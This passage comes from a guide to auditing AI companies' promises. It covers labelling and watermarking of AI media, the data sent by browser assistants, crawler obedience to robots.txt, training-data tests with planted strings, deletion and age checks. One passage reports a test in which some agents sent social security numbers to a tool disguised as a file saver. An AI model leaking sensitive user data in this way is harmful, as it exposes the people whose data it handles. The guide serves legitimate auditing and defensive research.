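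| The user saves and uploads the file | Check the exact copy about to go online, and upload it from both a phone and a computer | The export method, the device or the platform's app |
| The platform reads the signal | Upload a file with an intact signal and look for a label after 24 hours | The platform |
| The viewer sees a notice | Open the post from a second account, in the app and on the website, and count the taps needed to find the label | The platform |

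If the copy on the phone has already lost its signal, the platform did not cause the missing label. If that copy still has its signal but only uploads from the phone go unlabelled, the platform's app is the more likely cause.

In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) ran most of these checks on 21 September 2026. They used ten generators to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, and found machine-readable signals in 15 of them. They then uploaded the files to four platforms. Instagram labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube, which received only videos, 5 of 8. In total, the platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61 per cent).

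The results for individual generators make it easier to assign responsibility. OpenAI's image and video both carried valid Content Credentials. Instagram and X labelled both files, but TikTok labelled neither and YouTube did not label the video. TikTok and YouTube were responsible for these failures, since both list C2PA metadata among the signals they use. Files from the generator Luma had a visible watermark but no machine-readable signal that the researchers could find, so it is harder to blame TikTok and X for missing them. YouTube labelled Luma's video anyway, perhaps because of the detection system it introduced in May. The test used only one file of each type and one empty account per platform, so any single result could be a fluke.

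The researchers also downloaded their posts again where they could. Most of the original metadata was gone, but Google's and OpenAI's tools could still detect their own signals. If someone saves such a post and uploads it elsewhere, the next platform therefore has less metadata to read. Only TikTok consistently added its own signal to the downloaded files.

### How many generators mark their output

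Many AI image generators don't mark their images. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, examined 50 widely used image generators. They made at least two images with each, inspected the files, and read the companies' documentation and any public code. Only 19 generators (38 per cent) used machine-readable marks, and five of those marked only some images. Nine put a visible mark on the picture, but five of them let users remove it through a setting or a paid plan.

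Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models in their own products used machine-readable marks. Apps built on other companies' models often did not, even when the model's developer marked images in its own product. A company's promise to mark images from its app is therefore weak evidence that other apps using the same model mark theirs. The 38 per cent may be too low because the researchers could not detect undisclosed watermarks, and because saving images from apps without a download button may have removed the metadata. It may also be too high because the researchers accepted a company's documentation as evidence of a mark.

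### Did every Sora video carry metadata?

OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) made the unusually testable claim that "All Sora videos also embed C2PA metadata". In *OpenAI Does Not Appear to be Applying Watermarks Honestly*, a user of the forum LessWrong tested this claim about the video generator by downloading videos from Sora's website on a Windows computer and examining them with the Content Credentials Verify website and a command-line tool.

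Neither tool found C2PA metadata in videos with Sora's visible watermark, the only kind that most users could download. The metadata did appear in a video downloaded without the watermark, an option for subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan. This showed that the software could read Sora's metadata when it was there.

Since OpenAI wrote "all", one original file without metadata is enough to refute the claim. But the tester didn't report in the forum post how many videos they checked, and a temporary fault on the website could have produced the same pattern. In October 2025, Washington Post reporters confirmed that their own Sora clip contained Content Credentials (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*). They didn't mention whether that clip had the visible watermark, so both results could be right. In a stronger test, a Pro subscriber would download the same video with and without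 the watermark, and a second person would repeat the check from an ordinary account on several days.

One commenter objected that C2PA metadata is not a watermark and that OpenAI's phrase "invisible provenance signals" probably meant something like SynthID. The tester replied that OpenAI had still promised C2PA metadata on every video. The tester is right, because OpenAI named the standard in its promise.

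The Post reported that the version of Sora for software developers added neither a visible watermark nor Content Credentials. That contradicts the promise about "all Sora videos", but not OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, which promised Content Credentials only for OpenAI's own products. The forum tester's result counts against both statements because the tester used OpenAI's own website.

OpenAI does not appear to have answered the forum post and did not respond to the Post's request for comment. On 23 March 2026, OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* repeated the C2PA claim but now promised visible watermarks on "many outputs" instead of all of them. OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on 26 April 2026, and its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September as the closing date for the API. Three days before that date, Rijsbosch and colleagues found valid Content Credentials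 on a Sora 2 video from OpenAI's Playground, a site where developers try out its models. Nobody can repeat the original test now, but anyone who kept an unaltered download can still inspect it.

### Indicator's two audits

The largest upload tests come from Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception. For *Tech platforms promised to label AI content. They're not delivering* (2025), Alexios Mantzarlis and Nasha Dutta published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33 per cent. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55 per cent. TikTok labelled videos from its own in-app tool but no others, and Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings, and told Indicator that labelling was still a work in progress.

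Mantzarlis repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. According to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 14 per cent of images (15 of 105). Every platform except Instagram had improved since October, and Google was attaching C2PA metadata more consistently.

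Whether a file got a label depended on the generator, the platform and the device used for the upload. A phone may save a new copy of a file before sending it, which could explain an effect of the device, but only a comparison of the copies would confirm this. The effect of the generator is clearer. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* traces many of the failures to platforms that looked for different signals from those the generators attached:

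| Platform | OpenAI's files | Google's files | Meta's files |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Labelled | Labelled | Missed |
| Pinterest | Labelled | Missed | Labelled |

Meta used the ordinary IPTC field, which LinkedIn apparently did not read. Google and OpenAI used different versions of C2PA, and Pinterest recognised OpenAI's version but not Google's. If Mantzarlis posted equal numbers of files from the three companies, missing one company's files would give each platform a score of 67 per cent. A test with only OpenAI's files would have given both platforms 100 per cent, and one with only Meta's would have given LinkedIn zero.

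For the same reason, the October and March figures do not form a reliable trend. The 33 per cent combines five platforms and includes TikTok's in-app tool, which the second audit left out. A platform that changed nothing could also score higher once Google began marking its files more reliably. The usual margin of error, about 7 points for Instagram's March result, does not account for a change in the mix of generators. To measure a trend, a tester should post the same number of files from the same generators each time, use the same devices, and publish a rate for every combination of generator and platform. Even then, the tester could not tell from the results whether publicity had caused a change.

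Comparing one generator at a time gives better evidence of progress. In March, Instagram seemed to ignore C2PA metadata, but in September it labelled both OpenAI files that Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded. Instagram probably changed something, although OpenAI had also added SynthID to its images and updated its use of C2PA in May.

A platform can have a low labeling rate without breaking a promise. When the Post uploaded its marked Sora clip to eight platforms in October 2025, only YouTube disclosed that it was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to open. TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would use Content Credentials to label AI-made video, so their missing labels conflict with that commitment. Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images.

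#### What viewers come across

Testers can also look for AI-made posts already online. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 400 posts found with search terms such as "war" and "police". They identified 43 deepfakes, meaning fakes that a viewer could take for genuine, of which 14 carried a platform's label. An earlier AI Forensics audit, *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), found no label on 58 per cent of the AI content it collected from TikTok in one round and 41 per cent in another. These studies come closer to what people see than uploading a test image does. But without the original file, a tester can't tell whether the generator omitted the signal, an uploader removed it or the platform ignored it.

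The studies also show why testers should look at a post as a viewer would. In 2025 Instagram's website did not show AI labels. It did by August 2026, but only 60 per cent of the labelled Instagram posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected displayed the label without a tap. The share on YouTube was 82 per cent. YouTube had moved labels for realistic AI content onto its short videos, called Shorts, and directly below the player on longer videos. It still puts disclosures about animated or slightly altered videos in the description.

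### Human-made files with AI labels

A labelling audit needs human-made files to measure how often platforms wrongly label them as AI-generated, just as a refusal test needs permitted requests to measure how often a model wrongly refuses. The September test had no human-made files, so its 61 per cent figure covers only how often platforms identified AI content.

Platforms sometimes label human-made work as AI. 404 Media's *Pinterest is drowning in a sea of AI slop and auto moderation* reports that Pinterest marked hand-drawn art as AI-modified. YPulse (2026) describes similar complaints from creators on TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and Substack, some of whom fear losing work with brands that forbid AI. The risk is greater when a platform guesses from a picture's appearance instead of reading a signal. PhotoWorkout's *Guilty Until Proven Innocent* reports that five general AI detectors audited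 by NewsGuard in May 2026 flagged an average of 13.3 per cent of authentic photographs, and the worst flagged 40 per cent.

As with model graders, even a low error rate can make a large share of the labels wrong if most uploads are human-made. An audit should therefore include an untouched photograph, a photograph edited with ordinary tools and a scanned drawing, and report how often each gets a label. Photographs with small AI edits belong in a separate group. PetaPixel's *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* (2024) describes a test in which Instagram labelled a photograph "Made with AI" after the tester removed a speck of dust with Photoshop's Generative Fill. The same repair with an older Photoshop tool did not trigger the label. Instagram had correctly detected the AI edit, but the label's wording suggested that AI had made the whole picture. European Commission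 guidelines from July 2026 treat the removal of dust spots as standard editing.

Testers can also check whether creators can correct a mistaken label. YouTube lets creators change a label that its detection system has applied. But according to MacRumors' *YouTube Will Now Automatically Label AI Videos Even When Creators Don't* (2026), the label is permanent if the video was made with YouTube's own AI tools or has C2PA metadata showing that it is fully AI-generated. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of 40 platforms' policies, found that only Pinterest and Vimeo described a way for creators to appeal when the platform mislabels human-made work.

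### The companies' own detectors

Outsiders need a public detector to read invisible watermarks. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for public detectors at 13 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Midjourney and TikTok. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven had no dedicated public detector. In 243 tests, only one of the other six companies' detectors correctly identified every image from its own company's generator.

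When a company's detector finds nothing in a file, the file may still be AI-generated, even by that company's own generator. OpenAI's tool gives no verdict in that case. EBU Spotlight (2026) reports that the tool also can't check video, and cites a July Reuters finding that Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own AI images after they were cropped. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could remove the signal. Testers should run each detector on unaltered files from its own company's generator, resized or compressed copies of those files, other companies' AI images, and ordinary photographs, and report the four results separately.

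### Labelling duties in California and the EU

Some of these promises are now legal duties. California's AI Transparency Act has applied since 2 August 2026 to companies whose image, video or audio generators have more than a million monthly users and are publicly accessible in the state. Most of the EU's rules are in Article 50 of the AI Act.

| Law | Who it covers | What it requires | In force |
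|---|---|---|---|
| California AI Transparency Act | Makers of large generators | A free public detector, machine-readable marks and the option of a visible label | 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, marking | Providers of generators in the EU | Machine-readable marks on AI output | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for systems already on the market |
| EU AI Act, disclosure | People and organisations that make deepfakes, except for purely personal use | A visible disclosure | 2 August 2026 |
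| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms | Measures against systemic risks, which may include labels on deepfakes | August 2023 |

Notebookcheck points out that a machine-readable mark need not be visible, so an AI-made image with no notice does not by itself show that the generator's maker broke EU law. The Digital Services Act also does not require platforms to label every AI-made post. Under the California AI Transparency Act, the duties for social media platforms start in a second phase that has not yet begun, according to Gonzalez of Compliance Week. The state's attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel enforce the Act. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* reports that lawmakers are already considering changes to several of the Act's requirements.

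Indicator described the seven missing detectors as apparent breaches, but it had used web traffic to estimate which companies were large enough to fall under California's law. Rijsbosch and colleagues found no machine-readable mark on Luma's files in September, when generators already on the EU market still had more than two months to comply. The same result from a new file today would be grounds for a complaint, although Luma could answer that it uses a watermark the researchers' tools can't read.

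## Testing promises about data

How far an outsider can test a promise about data depends on where the data is. A tester can open an image file to look for a label, but most of what a company does with users' data happens on the company's own servers.

| Where the data is | What an outsider can observe | Example of a promise |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the user's device | The data itself and its first recipient | The product does not collect the pages a user visits |
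| On a website | Which pages a company's crawler requests | The crawler obeys the site owner's instructions |
| In a model's answers | Signs that the model has learned a planted text | The company does not train on certain data |
| Inside the company | Almost nothing | Deleted chats leave storage within 30 days |

### What leaves the user's device

Browsers encrypt nearly everything they send, so someone watching the connection can see where data goes but not what it contains. To read the contents, a tester runs an intercepting proxy, a program that relays traffic between the browser and the internet. The tester also sets the test browser to trust the proxy's security certificate, which lets the proxy decrypt each message, record it, encrypt it again and pass it on. For legal reasons, testers should intercept only their own traffic.

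The tester then compares the recording with the privacy policy. The policy should name the types of data the company collects and who receives them, and the recording contains the content and destination of each message. A data type or recipient that appears only in the recording is a possible breach. Testers can make the data easy to find in the recording by typing an invented value into each page, such as a surname that nobody has.

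Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025), in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, used this method on ten popular AI browser assistants, which are Chrome extensions that summarise web pages and answer questions about them. They tested each assistant on ten kinds of public site, such as news and shopping, and ten kinds of private site, including a health portal, an email account, a tax office and a bank, using one website of each kind. In each of the 200 experiments, they opened the page in a fresh browser profile, asked the assistant for a summary and then asked a question about the content.

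Nine of the ten assistants generated their answers through their makers' servers. Some also sent data to analytics services, which track how people use a product:

| Assistant | Sent to its maker's servers | Sent to other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Harpa | The full page on all 20 sites | The page's address, to Mixpanel |
| Merlin | Page content, and text typed into forms | The user's question, to Google Analytics |
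| MaxAI | Page content | The page's address, to Mixpanel |
| TinaMind | Parts of pages | Chat and user identifiers, to Google |

An assistant that runs on a server needs the page's text to summarise it, so sending that text when the user asks for a summary is not in itself a breach. Merlin's handling of forms is harder to defend, because it sent its maker a social security number that the researchers had typed into a tax refund form, and a summary didn't require that number. Answering the user's question didn't require sending it to Google Analytics either.

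Perplexity's assistant sent only the page's address to Perplexity's server, which fetched the page itself. The server was not logged in to the user's accounts, so it could summarise a news article but never received a private medical record. Another assistant, Wiseone, asked for the user's consent on each new site.

Vekaria and colleagues accuse Harpa of violating its own stated practices, because its Chrome Web Store page claimed "we do not collect or sell userdata". But the paper's overview of the extensions lists website content and browsing history among the data types Harpa disclosed. Harpa's statements therefore conflicted, and a tester should quote both. Merlin's disclosures covered personally identifiable information and location but not website content, although the extension collected content from all 20 sites.

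The paper also makes the doubtful claim that collecting health records is a clear violation of HIPAA, the US health privacy law. HIPAA mainly binds healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, and probably doesn't cover an extension that a patient chooses to install. It is easier to show that a company's traffic doesn't match its own published statement than to show that the company broke this law.

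A proxy on the user's device shows only the first recipient of the data. If Merlin's maker passes a page on to another company, the recording won't show it. Some phone apps also reject a proxy's certificate, so the tester can't read their traffic this way. The researchers used their own personal accounts on the private sites, so the assistants' makers received real records. Accounts filled with invented data are safer where the site allows them.

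#### AudAgent

Comparing traffic with a policy by hand becomes slow when the product is an AI agent, a program in which a model uses tools such as web search or email to carry out a task. Each step may send data to a different company. Zheng, Chen and Hu (2025), in *AUDAGENT*, present a tool that makes the comparison automatically while the agent runs. It works in four steps:

1. Four language models separately read the privacy policy and extract each type of data, along with the conditions for collecting, using, sharing and keeping it. AudAgent keeps the entries on which at least three models agree.
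2. A program on the user's own computer searches the agent's messages for sensitive data, such as email addresses.
3. AudAgent matches each item to the policy's broader terms, so that an email address counts as contact information, and checks whether the policy allows that use and that recipient.
4. It displays the flow of data and flags or blocks anything that breaks a rule.

The vote in the first step is meant to reduce misreadings. If each model judges an entry correctly with probability α, and *m* of *M* models include it, then:

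> confidence that the entry belongs = 1 / (1 + ((1 − α) / α)^(2m − M))

If each model is right 80 per cent of the time and three out of four agree, confidence in their shared answer is about 94 per cent, assuming the models make mistakes independently. Like model graders, they may share blind spots, so the true figure is probably lower.

Zheng and colleagues measured how well AudAgent detects sensitive data on 100 samples from each of two datasets. On one dataset, it found 75 per cent of the sensitive items, and 86 per cent of its detections were correct. On the harder one, those figures fell to 52 and 64 per cent, so a report from AudAgent with no violations is weak evidence that an agent kept to the policy. The tool added 0.1 to 0.5 seconds to a task in the three agents that could complete it.

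Neither of the paper's main demonstrations showed a company breaking its own policy. In one, an agent running on Claude looked up an invented person called Bob and sent his email address to a search tool. Anthropic's policy allowed the agent to collect and process Bob's data, and AudAgent flagged this because the researchers had added a rule against sharing the address.

The other demonstration used social security numbers, which none of the four providers' policies specifically protected. All four agents refused to enter a number into a web search tool. When the researchers disguised that tool as one for saving files, the GPT-4o agent still refused and the DeepSeek agent asked for confirmation, but the Claude and Gemini agents went ahead. AudAgent can block this with its own built-in rule. That may be useful protection, but an auditor should report breaches of the company's policy separately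 from breaches of rules that the auditing tool or the tester added.

AudAgent also can't verify how long a company keeps data. It measures how long an item keeps reappearing in the agent's traffic, but it can't detect a copy in the company's storage.

### What a company's crawler fetches

AI companies use crawlers, programs that visit web pages automatically, to collect training data and to look things up for users. Site owners can use a text file called robots.txt to state which crawlers may visit which pages. *terms.txt* (2026) points out that the file only signals a preference. But several AI companies promise that their crawlers will obey it, and site owners can test whether they do.

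A tester can check whether crawlers obey robots.txt by building a honeypot, a website designed to attract crawlers and record what they do. The tester writes a robots.txt file that forbids certain pages and links to the site from existing pages so that crawlers can find it. The site logs the time of every request, the page requested, the sender's internet address and the user agent, which is the name the crawler gives for itself. If a crawler reads the file and then requests a forbidden page, the tester has evidence that it disobeyed.

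#### Six months with two sites

*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on two websites that ran from September 2024 to March 2025. One site's robots.txt file barred all crawlers, and the other's barred AI crawlers by name. Nine AI crawlers visited without prompting, and seven obeyed, including those of Amazon, Anthropic, Apple and Meta. ByteDance's Bytespider read the file and ignored it. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when a ChatGPT user asks for them, visited once without reading the file.

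The researchers also asked AI assistants to open the sites. The crawlers built into ChatGPT and Meta's assistant obeyed robots.txt, so ChatGPT-User's earlier visit may not have been typical. Of 23 crawlers that other companies ran for apps in ChatGPT's store, only one consistently read and obeyed the file, and 20 never requested it. A test of OpenAI's own crawlers would have missed these failures, even though users reach those apps through ChatGPT.

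#### Promises beside measured compliance

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) used a busy university website instead of a honeypot. They first recorded crawlers' normal behaviour, then tried three sets of instructions for two weeks each. The first asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, the second limited most of them to one part of the site, and the third banned most of them entirely. Eight crawlers, including Google's, were exempt from the limits on access.

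| Crawler | Company | Promised to obey? | 30-second wait | One part only | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes | 97.3% | 100% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 48.0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 63.4% | 30.5% | 100% |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 84.1% | 44.4% | 4.3% |
| BrightEdge | BrightEdge | Yes | 100% | 28.4% | 0% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 93.3% | 90.0% | 20.2% |
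| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 39.8% | 0% | 2.8% |

The figure for the full ban is the share of a crawler's requests that were for robots.txt, the only file it was still allowed to fetch. A crawler that fetched robots.txt ten times and ten forbidden pages would score 50 per cent, so a tester should also report the number of forbidden pages fetched. The 30-second figures are weaker evidence of compliance because many crawlers already left gaps that long before any request to wait. The request to wait is also not part of the official robots.txt standard.

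Amazonbot obeyed robots.txt almost perfectly, as Amazon had promised. BrightEdge, a search-marketing company, made the same promise, but its crawler never requested robots.txt during the three tests and took pages that the file disallowed.

Apple may have done what it said it would, although Applebot's results look like an even more prominent broken promise. Applebot scored 4.3 per cent under the full ban, and its behaviour did not differ detectably from before, yet it obeyed on both of Liu and colleagues' sites. A likely explanation is an unusual rule in Apple's guidance for site owners: if a robots.txt file names Googlebot but not Applebot, Applebot follows the instructions for Googlebot. Kim and colleagues' file exempted Googlebot from the ban by name and did not mention Applebot. A tester could find out whether this rule explains the result by adding Applebot to the file by name.

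The two studies also disagree about what Perplexity promised. Kim and colleagues recorded no promise to obey robots.txt, while Liu and colleagues recorded one. Perplexity may have changed its documentation, or the researchers may have read different pages. Dated copies of those pages would help settle how to judge PerplexityBot's 20.2 per cent.

#### Old instructions and false names

Crawlers often save a copy of robots.txt instead of reading it before every visit, so a crawler with an old copy can break a new rule without deliberately ignoring it. Google's guideline is to check the file again every 24 hours. On three other university sites, however, fewer than 40 per cent of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked it at least once in every seven-day period.

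This may explain GPTBot's odd results. It scored only 30.5 per cent when the university first limited access to one part of the site, but 100 per cent under the full ban that followed. By then, it may have read the earlier restriction. Leaving robots.txt unchanged for months, as Liu and colleagues did, reduces this problem. Testers who change it can analyse the first few days separately. A missing request for robots.txt doesn't prove disobedience, because the crawler may be using a saved copy.

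Impersonation can make a company appear to break a promise it has kept. A crawler identifies itself with a line of text called a user agent, which anyone can copy, so anyone can send requests under the name GPTBot. Kim and colleagues looked for crawlers that sent more than 90 per cent of their requests from one network, and treated the few requests from other networks as possible impostors. They found such requests under the names of 18 crawlers. For Googlebot, these accounted for only 33 of 9,103 visits. Impersonation therefore probably explains little of the violations they measured, though the university's security tools may already have blocked other impostors.

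Checking which network a crawler's traffic comes from is not always enough to identify it. Most of ClaudeBot's traffic came from Amazon's cloud service, where an impostor could also rent a server. Comparing each visitor's IP address with a list published by the crawler's owner is a better check. At the time of Liu and colleagues' study, Amazon, Apple and OpenAI published such lists, but Anthropic did not.

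A company could also hide its disobedience by sending a crawler that identifies itself as an ordinary browser, or by getting the same pages from a supplier or a public archive such as Common Crawl. The honeypot's log would then contain no visit under the company's name.

A log also can't show whether a company honours every request not to train on a site. Google and Apple let owners refuse AI training by listing the names Google-Extended and Applebot-Extended in robots.txt, but no crawler uses these names. The companies' ordinary crawlers still visit to index the site for search, and the owner can't see what the companies do with the pages afterwards.

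### What reappears in a model's answers

An AI product may repeat information a user gave it because it has stored that information with the user's account. Vekaria and colleagues tested ten assistants for this by posing as a rich millennial man from southern California who liked horse riding. They revealed these five traits through searches and then asked the assistants about them. Four assistants gave the expected answers on all five.

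The researchers also asked the same questions without revealing anything first. Two of those four assistants, Sider and Monica, still gave the expected answers about age and interests, so their answers about these two traits are not evidence that they remembered anything.

It is harder to establish that a company trained its model on a text. Models tend to assign a higher probability to text from their training data, but also to text that is simply predictable. A tester therefore has to know what probability the model would have assigned to the text without training on it. The most powerful tests estimate this by training extra models for comparison. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) points out that an auditor who has only a company's finished model can't do this.

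In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) explain why two obvious tests cannot prove that a model was trained on particular text. A newspaper could compare its old articles with articles published after the model's training ended, but the newer ones mention new events, so the model may assign them a lower probability for that reason alone. The newspaper could instead compare a published article with unpublished drafts, but the final version is usually more polished and other websites may have quoted it, so the model may assign it a higher probability even if it wasn't trained on the article itself.

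The paper illustrates the effect of publication with *Harry Potter*. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked the hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because it would have learned the name from reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles.

#### Planting random strings

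Zhang and colleagues propose planting text that nobody else has a reason to repeat. The tester generates many random strings of the same length and format, publishes one of them at random and keeps the others secret. The published string can go in a part of a web page that crawlers read but visitors don't see. After the company releases a new model, the tester ranks all the strings by the probability the model assigns them. If the published string is near the top, the model has probably trained on it.

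The chance of a false alarm follows from the random choice. Suppose there are *N* strings, and the tester will accuse the company only if the published one ranks among the top *k*. If the company did not train on that string, the choice of string had no effect on the model. At most *k* strings can occupy the top *k* places, and each of the *N* strings was equally likely to be the published one. So:

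> chance of a false alarm ≤ k / N

With 1,000 strings and a cutoff at the top 10, the chance is at most 1 per cent. The tester can calculate this without knowing anything about the company's training data.

A tester can also use matched pairs of strings and toss a coin to decide which one in each pair to publish. If the company trained on none of the published strings, the model should favour the published one in about half the pairs. With 20 pairs, the chance that it favours 16 or more of the published strings would then be about 0.6 per cent.

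These calculations hold only if the secret strings stay secret. A tester who pastes them into a chatbot before the test has given them to the company. The published strings must be meaningless, so that nobody quotes or discusses them. The tester should also turn off web search, because a chatbot that finds the page during the conversation could repeat a string without having trained on it.

#### Why a null result proves little

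A model can train on a string without learning it well enough for a test to detect. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) studied this with BLOOM-176B, whose training data is mostly public. They compared the model's response to hashes (long, almost random codes) in that data with its response to new random codes. Detection became reliable only for hashes that appeared at least about 90 times. Some 128-character hashes were detectable after 12 appearances, whereas 32-character ones needed more than 100.

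Other experiments found similar limits. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, inserted invented passages into books and trained a small model on them. Their test correctly told passages in the training data from passages outside it only about 75 per cent of the time, even for longer passages repeated many times. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a simpler test on ordinary text that appeared only a few times in the training data. It found no meaningful sign that the model had been trained on that text.

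A company may also remove duplicates or meaningless text before training, or save the data for a later model. Most consumer chatbots don't reveal the probabilities that these tests need. The tester can instead give a chatbot the start of a planted text and ask it to continue. If it correctly supplies a random nine-digit number, luck is a poor explanation, because a single guess has a one-in-a-billion chance of being right. If it fails, it may still have been trained on the text.

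This makes it hard to test a promise such as OpenAI's not to train on temporary chats. The tester might have to send the same string in dozens of chats, which could look like spam. As a check, the tester can plant a second set of strings in ordinary chats with training allowed. If the model shows no sign of those either, the test is probably too weak to support any conclusion about the temporary chats. But if the model clearly favours the strings from temporary chats, the tester has strong evidence of a breach.

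### What happens inside the company

Users can see that a deleted chat is gone from their history, but not whether the company still stores it or whether an employee has read it. Testers can plant strings in data that a company promised not to train on. This may occasionally reveal that the company trained on the data, but it can't confirm that the company kept its promise.

Vekaria and colleagues deleted chat histories and saved memories between experiments so that one test wouldn't affect the next. They acknowledged, however, that the assistants' makers might have kept records on their servers.

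In the EU and UK, people can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. A tester can do this before deleting a chat and again after the promised deletion deadline. Finding the chat in the second copy is good evidence of a broken promise, but its absence doesn't prove deletion, because the tester is relying on the company to disclose everything it still holds.

Most of what the public knows about whether companies keep these promises comes from people with legal powers or inside access. For example, Everalbum, which made a photo storage app called Ever, promised to delete the photos and videos of users who deactivated their accounts. In January 2021 the FTC alleged that the company had deleted none of them until at least October 2019. It also alleged that Everalbum had used photos from the app to develop facial recognition technology. The settlement required the company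 to delete the deactivated users' photos and videos, as well as the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

A former user of Ever could not have discovered this by testing the app, because the files were on Everalbum's servers, but the FTC could demand internal records. A settlement is not a court's finding that every allegation was true, and an auditor who cites one should say so.

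Court orders can also reveal that a company's usual deletion schedule no longer applies. In May 2025 a judge in the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. For several months, many chats that users had deleted stayed in storage beyond the usual 30 days. OpenAI did not break a promise by obeying the court, but users could not have detected the change from their chat history.

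Leaks can expose practices that a company has not disclosed to a regulator or court. An internal message about staff reading private chats could be important evidence, but a tester would need to confirm that it was genuine and check whether the practice continued. A single document may also omit exceptions or later corrections.

An inspector can test deletion by creating a chat that contains a unique string, confirming that the string appears in the company's storage, and deleting the chat. After 30 days, the inspector searches for the string in the live databases, backups, logs and any datasets set aside for training. The search also has to cover suppliers' systems if the company sends them copies. To check staff access, the inspector can compare the log of who opened conversations with the reasons the company allows, and open a test conversation to check that the log records it.

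## Testing age checks and other access controls

With an access control, a company promises that people of a certain age, place, identity or payment tier will get one version of a product and everyone else another. The company rarely sees the trait itself. OpenAI sees the date of birth that someone typed in, which may be false. A tester therefore has to record the user's true trait, the trait the user declares, and the version the user receives. For ChatGPT's teenage version, the possible results are:

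| True age | Stated age | Gets the teenage version | Gets the adult version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | Under 18 | Correct | Wrongly admitted |
| Under 18 | 18 or over | Correct, through age prediction | Wrongly admitted |
| 18 or over | 18 or over | Wrongly shut out | Correct |
| 18 or over | Under 18 | OpenAI acted on the stated age | OpenAI did not act on the stated age |

Two error rates follow:

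> wrongly admitted = under-18s who get the adult version / all under-18s tested
>
> wrongly shut out = honest adults who get the teenage version / all honest adults tested

The tester should report the rate of wrongful admission separately for teenagers who gave their real age and those who didn't. The rate should be close to zero for those who gave their real age, because OpenAI only has to act on what they entered. For the others, it depends on age prediction, software that estimates a user's age from how they use the account.

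As with refusal filters, reducing one error usually increases the other. Suppose that 10,000 accounts list an adult's age but 500 of them belong to teenagers, and that the software moves 80 per cent of the teenagers and 5 per cent of the adults to the teenage version. It would move 400 teenagers and 475 adults, so most of the people it moved would be adults. If the company demands stronger evidence before moving anyone, fewer adults will lose features but more teenagers will stay in the adult version.

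OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) promised to default to "the under-18 experience" when a user's age was in doubt. Three months later, *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) promised only "a safer experience", which could be something between the teenage and adult versions. This difference matters for the largest published test of OpenAI's age controls.

### How the Youth AI Safety Institute tests a product

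The Institute, whose complaint about missing alerts is described above, assesses AI products that children use. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes the process. Researchers ask the company for information, list the product's features and write a test plan. They then pose as different kinds of teenagers, often repeating prompts because answers vary. The company sees the findings before publication and can correct factual errors but can't edit the conclusions.

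The Institute rates products against eight principles, such as safety and fairness, and pays special attention to severe harms that it calls Red Lines. It expects a product to respond properly to clear disclosures of a crisis at least 95 per cent of the time. The overall rating combines how serious each harm is with how likely it is. Even an infrequent severe harm is enough for the worst rating, "Unacceptable", so a product could get that rating even if its maker has kept every promise about it.

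#### ChatGPT before and after 18 August

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, it promised to place teenagers in the teenage version automatically, alert parents about eating disorders, provide tools that discourage shortcuts in homework, and remind users to take breaks. It also ruled out romantic talk, anything that makes a teenager rely on ChatGPT emotionally, and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings. According to Fortune (2026), the aim was to make the product safe even for teenagers whose parents don't use the parental controls.

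The Institute had already begun testing ChatGPT on teenage accounts, so it could repeat its prompts after the launch. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, the full text of the October assessment, reports results from more than 4,000 prompts, about half from 13 July to 17 August and half from 25 August to 28 September. The testers gave most accounts an age between 13 and 17 and generally kept the default settings.

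OpenAI introduced the new version gradually, so the testers confirmed that their accounts had it before starting the second round. Individual features still arrived at different times. The eating-disorder alerts, for example, did not start until 10 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI announced them. Testers should therefore check whether an account has each feature under test, as well as which age category it is in. Users can find the age category in their settings, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

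The Institute ran all its tests from accounts in the San Francisco Bay Area. It did not test voice conversations or image generation, and did not calculate how often its graders agreed.

### Teenagers with adult accounts

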